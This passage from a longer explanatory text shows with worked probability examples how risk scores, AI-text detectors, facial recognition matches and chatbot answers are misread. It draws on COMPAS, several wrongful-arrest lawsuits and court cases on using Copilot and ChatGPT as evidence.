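Even where risk is relevant, a threshold chosen for one decision may be wrong for another. Let p be the probability that someone will reoffend. Let c be the harm of intervening when the person would not have reoffended, and d the harm of failing to intervene when the person would have. Suppose too that the intervention works. It then does more good than harm on average if

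p × d > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + d).

If wasting a place on a job-training course is a quarter as bad as denying one to someone who needed it, the threshold for offering a place is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, risk of reoffending. If a needless extra year in prison is four times as bad as a missed chance to prevent a crime, the threshold for the extra year is 80%. A person with a 50% risk should then get the course but not the extra year. These weights are invented, and many people would reject any sentence based on a crime that hasn't happened. Still, "high risk" on a list of candidates for training clearly does not mean "high enough for prison". A judge could not apply these thresholds to the COMPAS bars anyway, because a score of eight out of ten is not an 80% probability.

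### COMPAS since the ruling

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS. According to its report for fiscal year 2025, it assesses people from intake onwards and uses the results for programme enrolment and supervision, which is close to the tool's original purpose. Six months before the ruling, the department had issued a memo, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). Norming sets the group with which a tool compares each person. It can correct a misleading comparison with a national sample, but only a validation study can show whether people with high scores reoffend more often.

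*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis based partly on the department's data, found that COMPAS was valid for predicting reoffending in general. The thesis also called for rigorous external validation, so this finding is not conclusive. Risk level did not necessarily correspond to sentence length, which Loudermilk Bhatia interprets as a sign that judges depart from the scores. In *Judging Risk*, a strong majority of the judges surveyed accepted that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a sizable minority were very uncomfortable with risk assessment, and one compared it to consulting psychics.

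Outsiders still have trouble examining such tools. Most of the tools that state governments use come from private companies, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* In *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal case in New York, the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality terms on an expert witness who was to examine it. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account of the Wisconsin ruling by equivant, the company behind COMPAS, presents the tool as an aid to judges in sentencing. A maker can broaden a tool's advertised purpose without changing the tool or testing it for the new use.

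### What a flagged essay proves

When software flags an essay as AI-written, the probability that a machine wrote it depends partly on the group of essays being checked. A teacher who sees a flag wants to know that probability, but the detector's published error rates measure how often it flags essays whose origin is already known. To calculate the probability from those rates, the teacher also needs the *base rate*, which is the share of essays in the group that are machine-written.

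Let s be the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of machine-written essays it flags. Let f be its *false positive rate*, the share of human-written essays it flags, and b the base rate. Out of N essays, bN are machine-written and the detector flags sbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are human-written, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. The probability that a flag is right is the number of correct flags divided by all flags:

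P(machine-written | flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A university runs 10,000 essays through it:

| | If 2% are machine-written | If 30% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 200 | 3,000 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 2,700 |
| Human-written essays | 9,800 | 7,000 |
| False flags | 98 | 70 |
| Probability that a flag is right | 65% | 97% |

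The detector is equally good in both columns. Two teachers may disagree about whether a flag is convincing because they disagree about how many students cheat. The same teacher should also read a flag differently depending on why the essay was checked. The base rate is probably higher if the teacher tests only essays that already look suspicious than if the university tests everyone. Even at 97%, the detector has flagged 70 honest students.

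False positives matter especially when cheating is rare. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only about 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written.

### Error rates vary with the writer and the setting

The calculation also assumes that the published false positive rate holds for these students, which may not be true. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, which is common in machine-written text but also in writing by people with smaller vocabularies. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though a machine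 had now edited the text. With a 61.3% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity, a flag would raise the probability of machine writing from 2% to only about 3%.

Those detectors are old, and some current ones do far better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the label "AI". But when they also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted less confident results, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. A similar rise, from 1% to 10%, would reduce the 65% in the table to at most 17%, even if the detector caught every machine-written essay. A teacher who treats "mixed" as a positive result to be safe has changed the threshold, so the low error rate no longer applies.

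The choice of detector matters just as much. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same documents. Detectors can also work well for non-native writers if developers build and test them for the setting. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues on essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test. Detectors built specially for those essays were almost perfect and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. This is good evidence for using those detectors on those essays, but not for using them on a chemistry student's lab report.

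There is also a limit that better software cannot remove. Schnell shows that if human and machine authorship are equally likely beforehand, even an ideal detector has an average error of at least

½ × (1 − TV).

Total variation (TV) measures how much human and machine writing differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, even the ideal detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Longer texts may provide more evidence, but no detector can establish with certainty whether a person or a machine wrote an essay that either could have written.

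### From a flag to misconduct

Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the share of sentences that look machine-written, a percentile or a rescaled model score, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text. Readers can also mistake the unit of an error rate. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites a 2023 statement by Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, about its false positive rate for sentences. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written sentences, and its errors were independent, a 50-sentence essay would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Errors probably cluster in practice, but a teacher who reads a per-sentence rate as a per-essay rate could badly underestimate how many essays contain a false flag.

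Even a correct flag does not prove misconduct. The "AI" labels of GPTZero and Pangram are for text that is entirely machine-written, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used them that way to study how AI-written applications fared. A disciplinary panel, however, has to decide whether a particular student broke a particular rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a detector's single score does not separate fully AI-generated prose from AI-assisted prose, and that people who are learning English may legitimately use AI for translation or clarity. If the course allows that help, the panel could wrongly find misconduct even though the detector correctly identified AI involvement. Drafts, version histories and a conversation about the essay are more direct evidence of what the student did than a detector's flag or a chatbot's answer when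 asked whether it wrote the essay.

### Three questions to ask about a score

Before relying on a score, a user can ask what its makers designed it to predict, which people they tested it on, and what decision the threshold was set for. Suppose a clinic buys software that flags patients likely to miss appointments, and the manager wants to give those patients' slots to others.

The software predicts missed appointments, which are a poor indicator that a patient doesn't need care. A patient may miss them because of a long bus journey or an inflexible employer. A face search's similarity score can also be misread. It measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

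The clinic should then find out who was in the test data. If the makers tested the software on adults in a large city, its error rates may not hold for children in a rural district. Even if the sensitivity and false positive rate held, a flagged patient would be less likely to miss an appointment in a clinic where few patients do.

Finally, the makers may have chosen the threshold with reminders in mind. An unnecessary text message costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to flag anyone with, say, a 10% chance of missing an appointment. If the probabilities are accurate, nine in ten of the patients at that threshold will turn up. That is fine for reminders, but if the manager has given away their slots, they will arrive to find they have no appointment.

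## How does a facial recognition lead become an arrest?

Police officers can misread the similarity score from a face search, and the mistake can put an innocent person in jail. Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of photographs and returns the faces that most resemble it. Under many police policies, the result is an *investigative lead*, which can guide an investigation but does not by itself identify a suspect. But by the time a case reaches a judge, officers may be presenting the lead as an identification without any new evidence.

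### From a camera still to a list of faces

The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in court on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, describes how a facial recognition search works.

1. An officer or analyst submits a *probe image* of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera.
2. The software finds the face, sometimes resizes or enhances it, and converts it into a *template*, a numerical code for the facial features.
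3. It compares this template with the template of each photograph in a database, the *gallery*, and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
4. It returns a list of candidates with high scores.

Some systems express the score as a percentage and others on a scale from zero to 1,000. According to Dillon's lawsuit, the software rated him a 93% match for a suspect. That cannot mean there was a 93% chance that he was the suspect, if only because several people can score 93% in the same search and at most one of them can be the suspect. The suspect may also be far down the list, which can include hundreds of faces, or not on it at all.

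The search result depends heavily on the probe image. Gallery photographs are mostly mugshots and driving licence pictures, taken from the front in good light, but a probe image from a security camera often shows a small, dark face from an angle. If the software enhances that image by adding detail the camera never recorded, the template will be based partly on invented features.

A low error rate on clear portraits in laboratory tests is weak evidence of how accurate a face search will be when it starts from a grainy still. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-search software, distinguishes between failing to find someone who is in the gallery of photographs being searched and returning a candidate for someone who is not. Both error rates vary with the quality of the photographs, the size of the gallery and the score that counts as a match.

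### Ten innocent candidates

Suppose that a gallery holds one photograph each of 10 million people, and that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The expected number of innocent candidates is the number of comparisons times the false match rate:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds them, the list has about 11 names, and a name picked at random has about a 9% chance of being right. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. An officer who hears "one in a million" may mistake it for the chance that a candidate is innocent, when it is the chance that any one innocent person would match.

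Better software reduces the problem, but it has to be extremely good before a match means much by itself. The table shows what happens in a search for someone who is not in the gallery, if errors are independent of each other:

| False match rate | Average number of innocent candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |

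Police can also lower the false match rate by requiring a higher score, but they will then miss more culprits whose pictures are poor. A higher cut-off doesn't help if the software always returns a fixed number of faces. Some galleries are also larger than the one in this example. Florida's statewide system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At one false match per million comparisons, each search would produce nearly 40 false matches, though some might be pictures of the same person.

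Other evidence can shorten the list quickly. Suppose police know the culprit is a regular at a local restaurant, and 5% of the people in the gallery live nearby. On average, only 0.5 of the ten innocent candidates will be local. A local candidate deserves serious attention, while one who lives 300 miles away is very unlikely to be the culprit.

### From candidate to suspect

Someone then has to decide whether any of the candidates is the person in the picture. A Maryland fraud case shows how a suggestion can become an identification at this point. In March 2020, a bank investigator sent a Montgomery County detective a memo about a woman who had impersonated customers to withdraw their money. According to the memo, which the ACLU (2026) quotes in a letter about the case, facial recognition software had "suggested" Kimberlee Williams as the suspect, and a comparison of arrest photos with the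 bank's security stills then "resulted in the identification of Williams".

Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that the investigator told police in two other counties even less, only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams. A member of an email list for police and private investigators had run the search, but the investigator did not tell the detectives who had run it or how. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail before the last charges against her ended.

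The detectives in that case also compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. The women probably did look alike, because the software had searched for someone who resembled the suspect. Comparing faces is difficult even for specialists, and the ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated tasks. Officers may also trust a machine's suggestion too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

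A photo line-up has the same weakness. Police show a witness the candidate's photograph alongside photographs of *fillers*, people known to be innocent. They choose fillers who resemble the candidate, but the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit, so an innocent candidate will often look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness may then pick the innocent candidate because they remember the culprit's face well.

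An example with invented numbers shows how strong the witness's choice is as evidence. Suppose a suspect has a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit (odds of 1 to 10) before the witness chooses, and a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time.

- If police found the suspect through a car registration, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by 60/10, or 6, and the probability of guilt rises from 9% to 38%.
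- If police found the suspect through a face search, the witness might pick an innocent look-alike 50% of the time. The odds rise by a factor of only 60/50, or 1.2, and the probability goes from 9% to 11%.

To get an arrest warrant, an officer must show a judge *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed the crime. A face match and a witness's choice look like two pieces of evidence that support each other. The judge can discount the witness's choice only if the application explains how police found the suspect.

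Officers sometimes leave a facial recognition match out of a warrant application. In a Cleveland murder case, police applied for a search warrant without mentioning that they had identified Qeyeon Tolbert with Clearview AI's software, according to The Record. They found a gun and other evidence in Tolbert's apartment, but a trial judge threw the evidence out. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the judge compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. One trial judge's opinion does not settle the law, but the comparison is a good one because a match, like an anonymous tip, may well be right, but a judge has little basis for trusting it until police follow it up.

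### Osorio v. Kilmer

A federal court in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man who had presented a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

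ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes Osorio's complaint that department policy allowed facial recognition to provide leads but not to establish anyone's identity by itself. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on the match without properly verifying it. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That is the test for *qualified immunity*, which protects US officials from many damages claims.

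Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. When deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a claim. Kilmer can still dispute the facts, and the judge rejected the immunity defence only for this stage. Other courts do not have to follow the decision. It still gives detectives a reason to look for corroboration, since one who doesn't may have to defend a lawsuit personally.

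Meredith's wording overstates what the software does. A face search can show that two pictures are similar, but not that anyone committed a crime. If Osorio's account is right, the detective drew that conclusion.

### Lipps and Dillon

Angela Lipps lived in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from the banks in North Dakota where a woman with a fake army ID had withdrawn tens of thousands of dollars. Investigators used facial recognition software, which suggested Lipps as a possible match. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. She had lost her home, her car and her dog by the time she was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

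According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026, and no court has yet ruled on her claims. She alleges in the lawsuit that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the description of the woman on camera. She also alleges that the city had no policy or training on facial recognition at the time, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo thought the search result was not enough for charges. TechSpot reports no response from the city or Heck.

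Lipps also claims that Heck did not disclose the source of the probe image, which was allegedly the photograph on the fake ID rather than a picture of the woman using it. If so, even a perfect face search could only have identified the person in the photograph. The police needed to identify the woman using the ID, and a fraudster can put someone else's picture on a fake ID.

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy security images through facial recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked him out of a photo line-up, and police arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

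The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes what the officer allegedly kept from the judge. A restaurant employee had called the culprit a "regular", but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate records found no sign of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. The records could not rule Dillon out, since a driver can avoid the cameras or use another car, but together with the distance they gave the officer good reason to doubt the match. According to the amended complaint, the witness at the line-up had also not seen the crime.

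The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff told ABC News that they could not comment (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, denied failing to train officers. It said search results "are never 'matches'" and that its training requires an independent investigation. In its view, the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon's photograph appeared in the results, and any officer who did so bears all the liability. The ACLU's original lawsuit named the Pinellas office as a defendant, but the July 2026 amended complaint does not.

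However, the Pinellas statement leaves out the line-up. The officer had a search result and a witness, and could have believed the witness was the independent evidence the training required.

### How many wrongful arrests?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on false face matches. By June the ACLU counted 15. The fifteenth appears to be Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail after a facial recognition search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The ACLU does not name Osorio, so the total is at least 16. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up.

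Nobody can calculate from this count how often a face search leads to a wrongful arrest, because the count doesn't include the number of searches US police have run. The count is also incomplete. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021 and Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but their cases became public only in January 2025 and April 2026, respectively. Other people may never learn that software led police to them, particularly if officers leave the search out of the warrant application. Innocent people who plead guilty are also hard to find.

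Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not measure the software's accuracy, because the count also depends on how officers check the results. A bad algorithm may cause no wrongful arrests if officers check every candidate carefully, while a much better one can cause several if they arrest whoever is at the top of the list. The ACLU says that in all the cases it knows of, police confirmed a search result by another visual comparison and made an arrest without meaningful independent evidence. Since the ACLU was looking for wrongful arrests, its list cannot show how often officers did the checks properly and dropped an innocent candidate.

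### The case for using leads

Police have a reasonable argument for running these searches. Supporters say the searches produce leads quickly and help solve cases that might otherwise go unsolved, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. The leads can be valuable even though each name is probably wrong. A search that narrows 10 million people to 11, one of whom is the culprit, leaves police with far fewer people to investigate.

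A lead with a 9% chance of being right is worth following if the follow-up does little harm. An officer can often find out where a candidate lives or how tall they are without disturbing them. Such checks could have helped in several of the known cases. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and the suspect was not visibly pregnant. An arrest does far more harm than such checks if the lead is wrong, so the same reasoning counts against arresting someone on a lead alone.

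More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology altogether. A ban prevents arrests like Dillon's, but it also takes away leads that careful officers could have used well. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how many crimes the searches help solve, how many of those police would have solved anyway, and how reliably officers do the checks.

### Written policies and binding limits

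Police departments with a lead-only policy try to keep the benefits of facial recognition by telling officers that a search result is only a lead. Some also print this warning on the result. In a New York burglary case discussed on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the police facial identification unit sent the detective a report that prominently stated that the "match" was only a lead and did not create probable cause.

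Jacksonville Beach had a written policy too. It described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the results. But according to the ACLU, the policy did not specify which checks officers should make before asking for a warrant, or what they should disclose to the judge. An officer who decides that two photographs show the same man has arguably made the agency's own determination, and an officer with a witness has arguably not relied solely on the software. An officer could therefore comply with the wording and still arrest the wrong person with no independent evidence.

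Another wrongful arrest led to Detroit's current, stricter rule. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software flagged his driving licence photo as a likely match for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Officers later admitted that the computer was wrong, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams accused the detective of misleading the judge by omitting information from the warrant application, and the city of having no policy on facial recognition at the time.

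Under the 2024 settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant on the basis of a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up alone. Indiana has a similar rule in state law. The difference from a "not solely" policy matters most in cases like Dillon's:

| Evidence against the suspect | "Not solely" policy | Detroit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | Not enough | Not enough |
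| Face search and line-up | Arguably enough | Not enough |
| Face search, line-up and independent evidence, such as fingerprints | May be enough | May be enough |

A supervisor can check whether an application contains fingerprints or phone records much more easily than whether an officer treated a match as "only a lead". The rule would work better still if it explicitly excluded an officer's own comparison of the photographs as corroboration. Police had no other confirmation in Kimberlee Williams's case, and such a comparison depends on the same resemblance as a line-up.

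*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses state laws that require probable cause or restrict facial recognition to serious or violent crimes. Limiting searches to serious crimes reduces the number of innocent people who appear in results, but it does not help officers interpret a result correctly. Such a limit might not have protected Dillon, who faced a very serious accusation. A New Jersey committee has approved a bill that comes closer to Detroit's approach by limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

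There is little evidence yet of how well the Detroit rule works. All three Detroit arrests on the ACLU's list took place before the settlement, between July 2019 and February 2023. That is encouraging, but the city might have had no such arrests in the following two years anyway, and some known cases took more than three years to surface. A proper evaluation would compare how many warrant applications before and after the settlement relied on a face search without independent evidence.

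Such a rule also depends on officers knowing that a face search took place. The bank had told two of the three Maryland counties that sought Kimberlee Williams only that someone had "recognized" her. Even if Detroit's rule had been in force there, detectives in those two counties might not have realised that it applied.

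## What goes wrong when a chatbot serves as calculator, survey or expert?

Detectives who run a face search know which task its makers designed it for, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single intended task. Its makers offer it for drafting letters, writing software, explaining illnesses and much else, so nobody can look up what its answer about a trust fund or the word "landscaping" is meant to be used for. The chatbot also seldom declines a task, since its training rewards answering. The company, hospital or person using it therefore has to decide its purpose.

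Some people set up chatbots as experts for thousands of strangers to use. OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom versions of ChatGPT, which outside developers make by adding a name, a description, instructions and sometimes tools such as web search. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) identified 6,233 medical ones, 690 of them from a single author. The researchers gave 1,500 of these chatbots a clinical scenario, five times each, and 25% to 30% scored below 0.8 on an automated measure of factual accuracy, a cut-off with no particular clinical meaning. Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the correlation between accuracy and number of conversations was close to zero. A name such as "Instant Diagnosis AI" is not evidence that the model can diagnose patients.

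Validation can make it legitimate to use a chatbot for a task nobody designed it for, so the objection that "off-purpose" is a poor label for a model with such broad abilities is partly right. But the amount of evidence that a chatbot does a task well varies a good deal from one task to the next.

### A damages figure nobody could repeat

Susan Weber managed a trust for her nephew, which included a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. She sold the house for $485,000 in 2022. The nephew claimed in a New York court that she should have sold it many years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness estimated what $250,000 would have earned in a Vanguard index fund, and used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to cross-check the calculations.

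At the hearing, the expert could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked. In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Jonathan Schopf (2024) describes how the court then entered the same question about the fund into Copilot on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge acknowledged that the differences were small (about 0.3%), but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence into question.

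Chatbot answers normally vary in this way. A language model scores every possible next word, or piece of a word, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, as a classifier does, and usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Before applying softmax, the model divides every score by a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. If three candidate words have scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first has a 94% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 74% chance at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the first word almost every time. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, asked an OpenAI model the same question at several settings. At the maximum of 2, the answer soon turned into gibberish, and even at zero, two answers differed in some details. A chatbot that searches the web may also find different pages each time.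 In a calculation, a small early difference, such as a growth rate rounded differently, carries through to the final figure.

A repeatable calculation would have started from a list of the fund's returns for each month, r₁ to rₙ, and a formula:

final value = $250,000 × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + rₙ).

The expert would also have had to state the dates, where the returns came from, and how the calculation treated dividends, fees and taxes. Anyone could then get the same answer to the cent, or change an assumption and see how the answer changed. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman makes the comparison with a spreadsheet, which an expert probably has to hand over so the other side can check the numbers.

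Copilot's unstated assumptions about fees and taxes probably mattered more than the variation between its answers. All three answers the court received imply growth of about 8.65% a year. If fees or taxes took 0.2 percentage points off that, the final value would fall by about $28,000, or ten times the gap between the highest and lowest answers. Nobody testified about whether Copilot's calculations allowed for either. Three identical answers would have looked reassuring, but they could still have left out fees and taxes.

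Chatbots have become better at calculation since 2024. The leading ones can write and run a short program, which prevents most arithmetic errors and leaves code that the other side can inspect and rerun. The user still has to save the code and the data, because the model may write a different program next time and treat dividends differently. The objection about broad ability is largely right for a plain calculation with stated inputs.

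However, better arithmetic would not have fixed this expert's damages estimate. He started his calculation at the end of 2004, but the court dated the trust's control of the house from January 2008. At a steady 8.65% a year, the later start would reduce $949,071 to about $736,000. He also did not know the difference between lost profit and lost capital as measures of damages. The judge considered lost capital the proper measure even if the trustee had done something wrong. By that measure there was no loss, whatever the index fund would have earned, because the house had made the trust money overall.

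The judge rejected the expert's figures for these other reasons and found that the trustee had not breached her duties, so the use of Copilot did not determine the outcome. The court still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that a court should hold a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. Goldman thought the special rule for AI was unnecessary because expert witnesses must already show their work.

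### What does "landscaping" mean?

It is less clear how to check a chatbot's account of what a word means than how to check a calculation, which has a right answer. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2024) had to decide whether an insurer should cover a contractor, James Snell, over an injury on a trampoline he had sunk into the ground. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. US courts usually give an undefined word its *ordinary meaning*, the sense in which ordinary speakers would understand it. The court ruled against Snell for a different reason, because he had denied in his insurance application that he built recreational or playground equipment.

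Judge Kevin Newsom had spent many hours on the meaning of "landscaping" and wrote a separate opinion about the experience. Dictionaries had left him unsure whether landscaping has to involve plants or serve a decorative aim. ChatGPT's definition included paths and fences and covered both practical and decorative purposes, which matched his own sense of the word. When he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT said yes, while Google's Bard said it depended on the definition and was a matter of opinion.

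Newsom proposed that judges consider chatbots as one source alongside dictionaries. Models learn from hundreds of billions of words of internet text, from novels to comment threads, so he expected them to predict fairly well how people commonly use a word. Asking a chatbot costs far less than running a survey. He also argued that a judge who publishes the prompts and replies reveals more of the process than one who picks a dictionary definition without explaining why.

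He was open about the weaknesses. When asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled but left out the woollen hat that the word also means in the American South. In retrospect, he preferred the general question about landscaping to the one about trampolines, because he thought a model should help with the meaning of a word rather than apply the word to the facts. He advised judges to try several prompts and models and to report the range of answers.

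Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about insurance claims and asked whether the policy covered each loss. They worded the question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", offering lettered options, or asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Under the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios.

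That headline figure is a little harsh, because the models included GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the most capable of the 15 models, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Still, a lawyer needs only one wording that produces the desired answer, and the researchers call searching for it "prompt shopping".

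They also compared the models' answers with an earlier survey that had put the same scenarios to more than 1,300 native English speakers, about 30 for each scenario. GPT-4 with the plainest wording matched best, predicting the majority's view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers reached 83% by using the survey answers to choose the best cut-off between yes and no, and a judge who already had those answers would not need a chatbot. GPT-4 could also be far off. In one scenario, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and the policy covered damage from water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did.

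Purushothama and colleagues think 83% agreement is not good enough, because the judge can't tell which answers are wrong. They also report a study by Martínez, who found almost the same level of agreement between GPT-4 and lay people in real disputes about ordinary meaning, but drew a more favourable conclusion. There, the model matched the lay consensus at least as well as the courts had. The disagreement is about what the model would replace. A tool that is wrong one time in six is a poor substitute for a survey, but it may be no worse than a judge's intuition.

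Newer models have fixed part of the problem. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning answered fairly consistently across different wordings but still matched human judgements poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording and correlate somewhat with people's views, yet can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. It suggests that a judge might ask for arguments on both sides and then evaluate them. These results support a distinction that Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein drew in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) between a model's inconsistent answers and the lack of proof that its answers measure what people understand, because engineers can make the answers more consistent without supplying that proof.

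### Filling a gap in a contract

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from a related task. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, typically one about what should happen if some event occurred. They described a situation in which the term would matter, asked lay people, lawyers and language models to predict the hidden term, and checked the answers against the original contract. Lay people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance would predict. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. When the researchers reworded contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed accordingly.

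The models comfortably beat the lawyers at reconstructing contracts, though nobody built them for that task. This result is a strong reply to critics who doubted that anyone could ever test such methods. It validates using the models to infer a term these parties wrote from the rest of their contract, but it doesn't show how ordinary speakers outside the contract understand "landscaping".

Even for contracts, the test differs from a judge's task. The parties had agreed on the hidden terms, whereas judges have to fill gaps where the parties wrote nothing, perhaps because they could not agree. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the same methods probably work for many of those gaps too. They also report that the models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. That was still better than any of the human groups, but it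 should worry a party who bargained for an unusual deal and now has to prove it.

### Synthetic survey respondents

A question about ordinary meaning may have no single answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that most critics ask whether a model can find the right meaning, and fewer ask whether a single right meaning exists. If 55% of people think a trampoline counts as landscaping, a plain "yes" is misleading. Newsom mentioned the idea of asking a model the same question many times and recording how often it answers yes. But that share depends on the model's scores and temperature setting, so 90 yeses in 100 attempts do not mean that 90% of people would say yes.

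Researchers in politics and marketing have tried to estimate real opinion more closely by using *synthetic respondents*. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio with a college degree, and tell it to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions that together resemble the population, and analyse the answers as if people had given them.

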